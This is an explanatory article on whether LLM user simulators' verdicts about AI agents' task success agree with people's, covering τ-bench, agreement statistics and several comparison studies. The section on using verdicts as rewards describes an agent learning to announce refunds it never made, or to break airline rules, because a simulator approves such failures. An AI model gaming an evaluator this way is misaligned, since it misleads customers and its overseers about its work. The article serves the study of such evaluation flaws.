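# Agreement between simulated users and people on whether an AI agent did its task

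## What is a simulated user's verdict?

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a conversation with an AI agent and pursues a goal that someone has written for it. Developers of agents for customer service, web browsing and similar work use simulators because testing every version of an agent with people would be too slow and expensive. The simulator's verdict is the opinion it often gives at the end about whether the agent did the task or how satisfied the user is. Developers can use these verdicts to choose between agents and to train them, so it matters whether people in the user's place would have given the same answer.

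### A customer-service task in τ-bench

Much of the research uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One of the shop tasks instructs the simulator to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. She should make both requests together. If only one is possible, she chooses the one that saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

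The agent never receives this instruction. It has a document of company rules and fifteen tools, seven of which change the shop's records. It has to learn what Mei wants from the conversation. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The agent should tell her the two amounts, 54.04 for the return and 41.64 for the exchange, and process only the return.

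The simulator works from the instruction and the conversation so far. It gets none of the agent's tool calls and has no access to the database. When it outputs a stop marker the conversation ends, and a program computes the score:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Each is otherwise 0, so an agent that processes the right return but never mentions 41.64 scores 0. A database check is a test that compares the final records with an expected result. It makes sense only if the task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the instruction until they could find no ambiguity. With the models they used, one shop task cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulator,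 which partly explains why the design caught on. *T1-Bench* (2026) still pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using assistant.

### Playing the user and rating the agent

In the Mei Davis task, the simulator only writes the user's turns, and the database check determines whether the agent succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, distinguish writing the user's turns from evaluating the agent. They report results for the two separately, because a model could write convincing customer messages and still rate agents very differently from people.

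The jobs are not fully independent, though. In one τ-bench run, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp, and the simulator authorised the exchange without checking the lamp's features. A model that misses the mistake while playing the customer will probably miss it again when giving a verdict.

A language model can also score a conversation without playing the user, in which case it is a judge model. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had models rate the same conversations as a user and as a judge. One prompt asked for a shopper's first-person view and left out the tool calls and the task. The other asked for an operations supervisor's view and included the full transcript, with the tool calls and the customer's goal. The shopper's rating counts as a simulator verdict because the model gives it in the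 role of the user, even though it only read the conversation. Because the two raters have different roles and see different evidence, a gap between their scores could come from either or both.

### Forms of verdict

The least explicit verdict is the decision to end the conversation. Customers may leave because they are satisfied and have no more to ask, but they also leave because they have given up. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that after a dialogue system failed to understand customers, about 64% gave more information, 17% switched to a human, and almost 10% quit. τ-bench does not treat the simulated user's stop marker as a sign of success.

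More often researchers put a question to the simulator. In a benchmark of web tasks, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, ask the model that played the user whether it believes the task was done. Zhou and colleagues use five possible answers:

- no, because of a policy issue that the agent clearly explained
- no, the task failed
- partially
- yes
- fully, beyond expectations

Some τ-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request, for instance when a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight and the airline's rules forbid it. A customer asked a plain yes-or-no question about whether the agent did its task may then answer "no" even though the agent did exactly what it should.

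A satisfaction score measures how pleased the user is, which can differ from whether the agent did the task. A customer can be pleased with a friendly agent that got nothing done, or annoyed by one that succeeded after asking twenty questions. Li and colleagues collect a satisfaction score from 1 to 5 alongside the answer on completion, and the survey by Zhou and colleagues adds ratings of efficiency, smoothness, human-likeness and willingness to use the agent again.

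Finally, a rater can give a score at every turn. Sun and colleagues had human annotators rate each point in a dialogue before reading the user's next message, so that the message would not reveal the answer. These scores show where a conversation went wrong, but don't by themselves establish how it ended.

### Who the verdict is compared with

Researchers need a reference to judge whether a verdict is right or wrong, and what an error means depends on which reference they choose. The people in the comparison, called the human reference, may be participants who held the conversation, annotators who read it afterwards, or real users with their own goals.

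Zhou and colleagues had 451 participants take the simulator's place on τ-bench's 165 tasks. Each person read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished and then filled in the survey. Participants know the goal and have gone through the conversation themselves. In this study they also saw traces of the agent's tool use, which τ-bench's simulator does not. But they were acting as customers, with no real refund at stake, and Zhou and colleagues list this among the study's limits.

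Taking part in the conversation also doesn't make someone able to judge the answer. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers used an AI assistant to check whether medical-records software met privacy and security requirements (NFR means non-functional requirement). One requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords. The assistant pointed instead to the code for resetting passwords, and the participant strongly agreed.

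Annotators are easier to organise, and several of them can rate the same conversation, which shows roughly how far people agree. Their knowledge of the task depends on what the researchers show them. The two annotators in the study by Li and colleagues had the dialogue, the agent's final answer, the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs and, where there was one, a profile of the simulated user. Unlike the simulator, they did not have the original task. If the simulated user forgot to mention a requirement, the simulator could still mark the agent down for missing it, but an annotator could not know about it. Some of the disagreement between the simulator and the annotators may therefore come from differences in information rather than judgement.

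Real users know what they wanted and find out later whether they got it, for example whether the money arrived. But nobody has written down their goal or what the database should contain afterward, so researchers can't run a database check or give a simulator exactly the same task. Records of real conversations also don't always include the users' own verdicts. Sun and colleagues included 3,300 customer-service dialogues from a Chinese online shop, but hired annotators, not the customers, gave the satisfaction scores.

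A polite message cannot change the result of the database check, which covers only the final records and, in τ-bench, whether certain figures appear in the agent's messages. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can break the company's rules and still score 1, for example by processing Mei's return without asking her to confirm. A score of 0 can also mislead. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed shop runs by hand and traced 4 of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. An agent also scores 0 if it finds another solution that the customer would happily accept, because the records will not match the expected ones.

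A simulator's verdict also changes with the evidence it gets. On tasks that change a website, Li and colleagues ask the simulator for a verdict when the agent reports back, and again after showing it what changed on the site. In 138 runs, the simulated user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent correctly stopped before submitting anything. The simulator judged 62% of these runs done at first, but only 7% after learning that the site had not changed. The agent had done what the user asked, but the simulator still had the original task, which called for a submission. The extra evidence moved its verdicts closer to the database check but further from what the user had requested. In some benchmarks, the simulator can gather evidence itself. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents that talk to users, describes a telecom domain in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where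 the user can also call tools.

### Predicting satisfaction before language models

Attempts to replace the user's opinion with a calculation are much older than these benchmarks. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to score spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service for train times. They assumed that the aim is a satisfied user, and that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and on what the conversation cost:

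$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ measures task success by comparing the facts that user and system exchanged (departure city, arrival city, time) with the correct ones, adjusting for matches that would occur by chance. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. The function $\mathcal{N}$ puts κ and the costs on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and $w_i$ come from a linear regression on satisfaction surveys. Researchers can then use the weights to predict satisfaction from κ and the costs without running more surveys.

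Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train-timetable agents. Agent A has the higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66), but its conversations are long and full of repairs, and agent B scores higher on satisfaction and on the fitted score. The framework therefore already allowed for users preferring a less successful agent. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports a function fitted to real data from a system called TOOT, which accounts for 55% of the variance in satisfaction and has task success among its more important terms. When Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues repeated the exercise with their programmers, task success dropped out of the model. They had only 32 dialogues for 21 candidate predictors, so this is weak evidence that success made no difference to users.

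User simulation developed alongside this as a separate method. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes satisfaction modelling and simulation separately. The first starts from questionnaires, and the second scores a system by the reward it earns with a simulated user. Sun and colleagues tried to combine the two. They had 40 annotators rate 6,800 dialogues, turn by turn and as a whole, and trained models to predict the user's satisfaction and next action from the conversation so far. They left writing the user's next message for future work. A language model can now do all three tasks from a prompt.

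Their five-point scale defines satisfaction largely by success. A 1 means the system failed to understand and fulfil the request, and a 5 means it fulfilled the request completely and efficiently. An annotator following this scale is therefore rating something different from a shopper saying how the conversation felt, though both ratings are called "satisfaction".

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent holds many conversations, each conversation gets a score called the reward, and training makes behaviour from high-scoring conversations more likely. This changes the agent's policy, which here means its way of acting, not the company's rules. If a task comes with a database check, the check can supply the reward and the simulator only has to play the customer. If nobody has specified the correct records, the simulator's verdict is an obvious substitute, with 1 for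 "done" and 0 for "not done".

Suppose the agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its conversations. Let $f$ be the false-approval rate, the share of failed tasks that the simulator approves, and $m$ the share of successful tasks that it rejects. The average reward is then

$$\bar{r} = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

Such errors can be fairly harmless in a one-off comparison of two finished agents. If $f$ and $m$ are the same for both agents and add up to less than 1, the agent that succeeds more often still gets the higher average score, given enough conversations, even though the scores themselves are wrong.

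Training removes that protection because it changes the agent's behaviour, and $f$ depends on that behaviour. Suppose $s = 0.6$, $f = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$, which gives an average reward of 0.66. If the agent gets better at the tasks and $s$ rises to 0.8, the reward rises to 0.78. If it instead learns to announce refunds it never made, and $f$ rises to 0.6 with $s$ unchanged, the reward also rises to 0.78. Training uses only the reward, so it reinforces both changes equally. Bodhwani and colleagues raise this concern about satisfaction scores in general. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimising an agent for their own fitted formula, because they expect this to produce wrong answers that convince more people. Rejecting good work can also cause harm. If the simulator gives the agent a lower score whenever it correctly refuses to change a basic economy ticket, the agent gets more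 reward by changing the ticket.

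## How is agreement with people measured?

The error rates $f$ and $m$ in the reward formula both come from a two-by-two table. Researchers collect one verdict on each conversation from the model and another from the human reference, then count the four possible combinations. Zhou and colleagues give such a table for 51 interactions:

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
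| Model: pass | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| Model: fail | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 51 |

GPT-5, the model in this table, judged the human participants rather than an agent. It checked whether they had played the customer properly and answered the survey responsibly. It scored each interaction out of 100, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those that scored at least 80. To test GPT-5's judgements, one of the authors independently labelled 51 interactions. The table therefore doesn't measure whether models can recognise a finished task, but agreement is calculated the same way.

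### Error rates

Raw agreement is the share of cases where the two verdicts match, here (34 + 9)/51, or 84%. The other eight cases are errors, which researchers can express in different ways:

- The false-approval rate is the share of failures that the model passes: 2 of 11, or 18%.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of successes that the model fails: 6 of 40, or 15%.
- The share of approvals that failed is 2 of 36, or 6%. The remaining 94% is the model's precision.

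Zhou and colleagues tested their judge on 51 interactions, which are too few to show whether it errs more towards approval or rejection. They describe it as conservative, and it did make six false rejections and only two false approvals. But the sample had almost four times as many good interactions as bad ones, and the judge wrongly approved a slightly larger share of the bad ones than it wrongly rejected of the good ones. One false approval more or fewer would change the false approval rate to 27% or 9%.

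People easily confuse the false-approval rate with the share of approvals that failed, because both count failed attempts that the simulator approved. Precision, the share of approvals that were correct, was the right figure for Zhou and colleagues, who wanted to know how clean their remaining data would be. For training an agent, the false-approval rate matters more, since it is the chance that a failed attempt earns a reward. The share of approvals that failed also depends on how many attempts fail, so it can change as an agent improves even if the simulator's error rates stay the same.

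### High agreement with poor rejections

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a table of verdicts from a simulated user. The simulated user asks an ambiguous question, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. It is given the intended meaning and judges whether the agent's answer fits it. Nine annotators from a university read the conversations in the role of that user. They also knew the intended meaning, but not the correct answer, and said whether the agent's last answer would have satisfied them.

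In 64 of 89 conversations the simulator and the annotators were both satisfied, and in 8 neither was. Only the simulator was satisfied in 7, and only the annotators were in 10. Raw agreement is 81%, lower than the 83% that a program would get by always printing "satisfied", since the annotators were satisfied in 74 of the 89 conversations. The annotators agreed with only 8 of the simulator's 18 rejections, and the simulator approved 7 of the 15 answers that the annotators rejected.

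Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. Klein gives the general formula for such coefficients as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Cohen computed $p_e$ as if the two raters gave their answers independently, each with their own actual frequencies. In the table of 51 interactions, the model passed 36 and the author passed 40, so

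$$p_e = \frac{36}{51}\cdot\frac{40}{51} + \frac{15}{51}\cdot\frac{11}{51} \approx 0.617$$

and κ = (0.843 − 0.617)/(1 − 0.617), or about 0.59. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Values below 0 are possible too, but as *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains, the lowest possible value depends on $p_e$, so kappa does not run from −1 to 1 like a correlation.

| | GPT-5, 51 interactions | Simulator, 89 conversations | Always "satisfied", same 89 |
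|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| False-approval rate | 18% | 47% | 100% |
| False-rejection rate | 15% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of approvals that failed | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0 |

The study sampled conversations partly by how they ended for the simulator, so the balance of 71 approvals to 18 rejections may not match ordinary use. A mismatch would distort the false-approval rate and kappa, but not the shares of approvals and of rejections that people agreed with. With only 18 rejections, the 95% interval for the share of them that people agreed with runs from 25% to 66%. In six cases where the simulator was stricter than the annotators, the answer did conflict with the intended meaning, so the annotators may have been lenient.

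Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of the errors, which matters a lot when a simulator supplies rewards. If GPT-5 had made six false approvals and two false rejections, kappa would still be 0.59, but the false-approval rate would be 40%.

### Graded ratings

Many simulators give a score rather than a yes or no. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *VISTA* (2026), two graduate students rated the messages of simulated users and reached an average kappa of only 0.45. They agreed more closely on how the conversations ranked, with a Kendall's τ between 0.47 and 0.66. Kendall's τ measures how often two raters put a pair of conversations in the same order, so occasional one-level differences can have little effect on it.

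Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two ratings:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

Before computing the error, Zhou and colleagues put each survey answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on a five-point question counts as 0.25. The error ignores whether the simulator's answer was higher or lower than the person's, so a simulator that is always too generous can get the same error as one that is too generous half the time and too harsh the other half. The average signed difference, simulator minus person, distinguishes the two cases.

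Spearman's correlation ρ compares only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's rank in the two sets of ratings, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose people rate four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the simulator rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Spearman's ρ is a perfect 1, although the simulator's ratings are all one point too high.

Bodhwani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score conversations from 25 agents. The two models' rankings of the agents correlated at 0.92, but GPT-5.5 scored about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale. An agent could pass a fixed threshold with one model and fail it with the other, so the researchers counted scores of 5 or higher as satisfied for people and Claude models, and scores of 4 or higher for GPT models.

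When the reference is either success or failure and the model gives a score, researchers often use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks successes above failures no better than chance, and 1 means every success scores above every failure. Adding a point to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so a developer cannot choose the threshold for "done" from the AUC alone.

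### The human ceiling

People also disagree with one another, so a simulator can't match all of them. In the study of ambiguous questions, eight annotators judged the same ten conversations. They were unanimous on six and split on four, including one even split. On average, two annotators agreed about 79% of the time, close to the simulator's 81% agreement with people across all 89 conversations. Ten conversations is a very small sample, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between the simulator and people would remain if a person replaced the simulator.

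A judge model's agreement with people can look better or worse when compared with how well people agree with each other. *EverydayBench* (2026) makes this comparison for a judge model and two annotators on two jobs. When they scored parts of a task against a rubric, the judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.628, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.642. When they decided whether a web page supported an agent's claim, the figures were 0.709 and 0.810. The judge agreed with the annotators more on the web pages, but fell further short of their agreement with each other.

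Agreement among people is also not a strict ceiling on how well a model can agree with them. In *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark of how voice agents recover from interruptions, the judge model agreed with people slightly better (kappa 0.45 to 0.51) than people agreed with one another (0.40 to 0.43). Each of its two studies divided the ratings among about 30 annotators, who each saw roughly 20 items and had their own rating habits. A single judge applies the same standard throughout, so a person may agree with it more often than with another randomly chosen person. A model that reaches the ceiling therefore isn't necessarily better than people at recognising success.

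The human verdicts also have to be independent of the model's. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations, kappa between the annotators' majority and a judge model was 0.31. It rose to 0.91 after the annotators reviewed the cases where they disagreed with the model, with its label and explanation in view. The study rightly treats the second figure as a sign of what annotators would accept, not as agreement.

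With more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can count large differences more heavily than small ones. In a study by Bodhwani and colleagues, three annotators rated the same 150 conversations and reached an alpha of 0.79 on satisfaction. The study's ceiling for rank correlation was 0.85, so a model with a ρ of 0.85 against people would do about as well as a person on that sample.

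Alpha and Cohen's kappa calculate expected agreement from how often raters gave each answer. Randolph's kappa assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance, so with two possible answers it equals $2p_o - 1$. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* warns that these different definitions of chance can lead to different conclusions about the same ratings. In *DyMT-ESB*, the annotators' agreement was 0.65 on Randolph's kappa but 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa, which is designed for several raters and uses the actual answer frequencies.

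The choice of agreement measure matters most when one answer dominates. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) adds an adjusted kappa because most of its labels were "correct", which lowers Cohen's kappa. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), annotators disagreed on 21 outcomes at first and on 18 after seeing a model's assessment, yet their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa can fall in this way when answers shift towards one label, because the shift raises the agreement expected by chance.

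Randolph's version has the opposite weakness. It gives 0.66 to the program that always prints "satisfied" and 0.62 to the real simulator. Reporting the whole two-by-two table avoids having to choose between the measures, if both outcomes occur often enough. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), all raters marked every reply as polite, so raw agreement was perfect but alpha was undefined. The sample also could not show whether any rater would have spotted a rude reply.

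### Single conversations and whole agents

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% rated the interaction differently, and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. In 35.3% of maths pairs, only one person reached the right answer.

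These people had separate conversations, so the differences in their ratings include how each conversation went as well as how strictly each person rated. Both sources of variation also affect a simulator that holds its own conversation. If a model instead reads a finished conversation, only strictness varies, so the upper limit on its agreement with people should come from several people rating that same conversation.

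Averaging removes much of this noise. Suppose a person's rating and a simulator's rating each equal the agent's true quality plus independent noise. Let $V_a$ be the variance in quality between agents, and $V_e$ the variance of the noise in one conversation. If each agent has $n$ conversations, the correlation between the two sets of averages is

$$\frac{V_a}{V_a + V_e/n}$$

If the noise variance is nine times the variance in quality, the correlation is 0.1 for single conversations but about 0.92 for averages over 100. Dou and colleagues mainly report results at a level in between, for 27 groups of about 17 conversations. Each group combines one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document.

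Bodhwani and colleagues found a large difference between agreement on agents' average scores and agreement on individual conversations. They compared a judge model with τ²-bench's automatic reward rather than with people, but the same statistics apply. Across 25 agents with roughly 150 conversations each, the judge's average scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the reward. Its AUC for telling whether an individual conversation succeeded was 0.73.

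The correlation was also higher because the agents' success rates varied widely, from 28% to 87%. Among the eleven most successful agents, it was only 0.25 to 0.51, depending on the judge. Averaging over more conversations wouldn't remove errors that recur with particular agents, such as those caused by Claude Opus 4.8 favouring other Claude models.

A developer choosing between two agents mostly needs their average scores to rank them correctly. Expected calibration error also uses averages, comparing how often an agent succeeds with simulated users and with people. In reinforcement learning, however, each conversation gets its own reward, so a high correlation between agents' average scores with simulated users and with people is weak evidence that the individual rewards are right.

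## Do simulated users rate an agent as people do?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran τ-bench with people in place of the simulator. They found that simulated users rate an agent more favorably than people do. But GPT-5.1, the simulator they examined most closely, was slightly less likely than people to mark the agent's task as finished.

### People and models in the same role

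Zhou and colleagues recruited their 451 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. All lived in the United States, their median age was 37, and 89% had English as their main language. They formed three separate groups, and each group covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

Next, 31 language models played the same customers, again with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Eighteen were proprietary models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and nine were open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The other four had extra training to imitate users or human conversation.

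The survey began with the five-way question on success. It then asked about the agent's efficiency, the number of its clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, how human-like the agent felt, how smoothly the conversation went, the agent's overall performance, and whether the person would use it again. These later questions each had three to five options.

### What the agreement scores mean

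For each task, Zhou and colleagues computed the mean absolute error between the simulator's survey answers and a person's. They averaged it over the tasks, repeated the calculation for each of the three groups of people, and turned the result into a score:

$$\text{agreement} = 100 \times (1 - \text{MAE})$$

The 27 general-purpose models scored between 68.8 and 78.3, and the four specialised ones between 61.6 and 72.8. A typical score of 74 means an average error of 0.26, or about one step on a five-point question. People scored 97.4 when compared with one another.

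A rater who picked answers at random would average between 50 and 70, depending on what people had answered, so the simulators' scores are less impressive than they look. The two lowest-scoring simulators got 61.6 and 63.3, which are within that range.

The human score of 97.4 is harder to believe. It implies an average error of 0.026, so on a five-point question two people would give the same answer about nine times in ten and differ by one step the rest of the time. These people had separate conversations with the agent, so their ratings should have differed somewhat even if they applied the same standard.

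The standard deviation of 5.0 that Zhou and colleagues report is also odd, because three scores that average 97.4, none of them above 100, can have a standard deviation of at most 4.5. They probably calculated the human score differently from the simulators' scores, perhaps by comparing group averages, where individual differences cancel out. In that case 97.4 is not the right human benchmark for the simulators, and the gap between them and people is smaller than the 20 or so points in the table.

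### Newer models did not agree better

The full results show no steady improvement from older to newer models:

| Model line | Agreement with people, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5-turbo 73.9, GPT-4o 73.7, GPT-5 74.5, GPT-5.1 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 3: 78.3, 4.5: 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5: 74.1, 3.7: 72.7, 4: 76.1 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 73.7, 2.5: 68.8, 3: 71.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3: 73.8, 3.1: 75.1 |

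Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest and weakest models in the study, came closest to people, but most of the differences between models are too small to rank them. Of the 27 general-purpose models, 24 scored between 71 and 77, and a model's score typically changed by about a point depending on which group of people it was compared with.

Extra training to imitate people didn't help. Models trained this way had the three lowest scores. The fourth such model, HumanLike-7B, is a further-trained Qwen2.5 model and scored 72.8, compared with 73.3 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B.

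All of these models are now out of date. By October 2026, Li and colleagues were testing agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Since the trend is flat, there is little reason to expect much better agreement from later models, though it is possible.

A developer who picks a simulator by its overall rank in this study would be choosing mostly on things other than how well its survey answers match people's. Zhou and colleagues rank simulators on a User-Sim Index with six equal parts. Four compare how simulators and people write, share information, ask questions and react to errors, a fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with each, and the sixth is agreement on the survey. If the eight survey questions count equally, the success question makes up one forty-eighth of the index. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index score, 76.0, but its survey agreement was an ordinary 74.3. Claude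 3 Haiku, which had the best survey agreement, scored only 61.8 on the index.

Other scoring methods can also fail to detect when simulated users misjudge an agent's work. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people and agents built things like web apps and games. They told some simulated users to approve the agent's work despite errors or missing requirements. They applied scoring methods adapted from three earlier studies, including the one by Dou and colleagues. The combined scores were higher for the simulated users that accepted broken work than for the unmodified ones.

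The researchers also made simulators favour one particular agent, then tried to filter out the biased samples using the measures from the τ-bench study. At a threshold that let through 5% of the biased samples, the filter kept only 10% of the normal ones. A simulator can therefore look realistic by these measures and still give verdicts too biased to use.

### Too favourable about the experience, not about success

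The agreement score ignores direction, so Zhou and colleagues looked separately at whether GPT-5.1 rated higher or lower than people. They chose it because its agreement score was close to average, and they describe the other models as broadly similar. The questions have different numbers of options, so the last column gives each difference as a share of the full scale:

| Question | Options | GPT-5.1 minus people, in steps | Share of the scale |
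|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent human-like? | 3 | +1.11 | +55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | +21% |
| Overall performance | 5 | about +0.7 | +18% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | −4% |

The biggest disagreement by far is about human-likeness. The options were "no", "partially" and "yes", so the gap of 1.11 steps puts people's average answer below "partially" and GPT-5.1's above it. If the eight questions count equally, this one accounts for roughly a quarter or more of GPT-5.1's total error.

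Some of that gap may come from the traces of the agent's tool use, which the participants could see but τ-bench's simulator can't. Some participants reported that these traces made the agent seem wordy. Watching an agent query a database probably also makes it seem less like a human shop assistant.

The claim that simulators are too positive therefore fits GPT-5.1's ratings of the experience, but not its answers about success. On average, a training reward based on willingness to use the agent again would be too high, while one based on the success question would be about right or slightly too low.

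A simulator can be about right on average even when many of its verdicts are wrong. If it approved 40 failed tasks and rejected 50 successful ones, it would look slightly harsh overall, but the agent would still be rewarded for 40 failures. A developer can therefore infer almost nothing about the false-approval rate from the figure of −0.15.

Simulated users may score the agent lower than people do because they recognise more of its correct refusals, not because they are harsher. This could happen if "no, because of a policy issue" counts as a low score.

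### Did the model and the person rate the same conversation?

Zhou and colleagues define the error using ratings that people and models give to the same conversations. But in the experiment they describe, each simulator holds its own conversation on each task, and they compute the error task by task.

A later test offers some evidence about which conversations the simulators rated, but doesn't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and reran five of the simulators. The simulators' behaviour scores changed, as expected with a different agent. Their survey agreement stayed the same to the first decimal for all five, which would be very unlikely if they had rated their new conversations. Either the simulators had rated the participants' conversations, which hadn't changed, or Zhou and colleagues reused the earlier scores.

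If the simulators rated their own conversations, they could give higher ratings than people while applying the same standards. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", the agent failed to verify the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its name and postcode in a full sentence and finished in three. Anyone would rate the second conversation as smoother. The agent's success rate also differed between simulated and human customers, so even their answers about task completion may describe different outcomes.

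If the models read the participants' conversations instead, the differences come from judgement and from what each side could see. This would be stronger evidence that simulators are too generous, but weaker evidence about simulators in normal use, where they rate their own conversations.

### Limits of the human ratings

The participants had no refund at stake, so they may have been less annoyed when the agent failed, or may have checked its work less carefully. It is hard to know how this affected the ratings. They were all in the United States and dealt with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Only the simulators dealt with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there are no human ratings of it.

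Three ratings per task are enough to estimate an average over 165 tasks but too few to show which tasks a simulator rates incorrectly, especially when the three people had different conversations.

GPT-5's screening of the participants could also have biased the comparison, because one criterion was whether their survey answers reflected the conversation. A participant who disliked a conversation that GPT-5 judged to have gone well could therefore have been removed. Such removals would make the remaining human ratings more like a model's, so the true disagreement could be larger than reported.

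### Ratings of the same conversation

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to tell, at least roughly, whether higher ratings from simulated users reflect more generous judgement or easier conversations. In the study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations with AI assistants about planning a trip, cooking a meal, choosing a gift or learning a skill, and simulated users held another 1,856. Both groups rated the assistant's answers from 0 to 2 on detail, practical usefulness and variety. Human annotators also rated the simulated users' conversations.

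| Rater and conversation | Detail | Practical usefulness | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, own conversations | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| Annotators, simulated users' conversations | 1.87 | 1.82 | 1.61 |
| Participants, own conversations | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.66 |

The top two rows cover the same conversations, which the simulated users rated more generously than the annotators did on all three questions. For practical usefulness, that difference accounts for 0.18 of the 0.42-point gap between simulated users and participants. The other 0.25 or so is the gap between annotators and participants, who rated different conversations.

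Several things could have caused that remaining difference. The simulated users talked only to GPT models, while the participants also used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The participants asked for specifics such as weather forecasts and web addresses, which led the assistants to make more things up. And annotators who only read a conversation may be easier to please than people who needed the answer.

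The simulated users' generosity is clearest in the conversations about cooking. Annotators gave 52% of the simulated users' conversations the lowest score for variety, meaning the assistant had offered only one option, while the simulated users gave that score to 0.3%. The simulated users also gave full marks for detail and practical usefulness in 99.7% of all conversations, so their ratings were almost no help in telling a good answer from a poor one.

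Bodhwani and colleagues found much better agreement with newer models. Their three annotators rated 150 τ²-bench conversations for satisfaction. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.846 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.827 for GPT-5.5, almost as high as the human ceiling of 0.85, so both models put the conversations in nearly the same order as people did. However, the annotators had not held the conversations either.

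These correlations depend only on the order of the ratings, so they don't show whether the newer models are still too generous. Dou and colleagues adjusted for the average and spread of each person's ratings before computing correlations, so their results don't show whether simulated ratings are too high or too low either. Their simulated ratings also came from a separate judge model.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-terra play the users and compared its satisfaction scores with those of two annotators on 987 results from web tasks. The model's score matched each annotator's exactly only about 37% of the time, and was within one point 78% to 80% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.37 with one annotator and 0.44 with the other. When the same model acted as an outside judge, kappa rose to 0.52 and 0.60.

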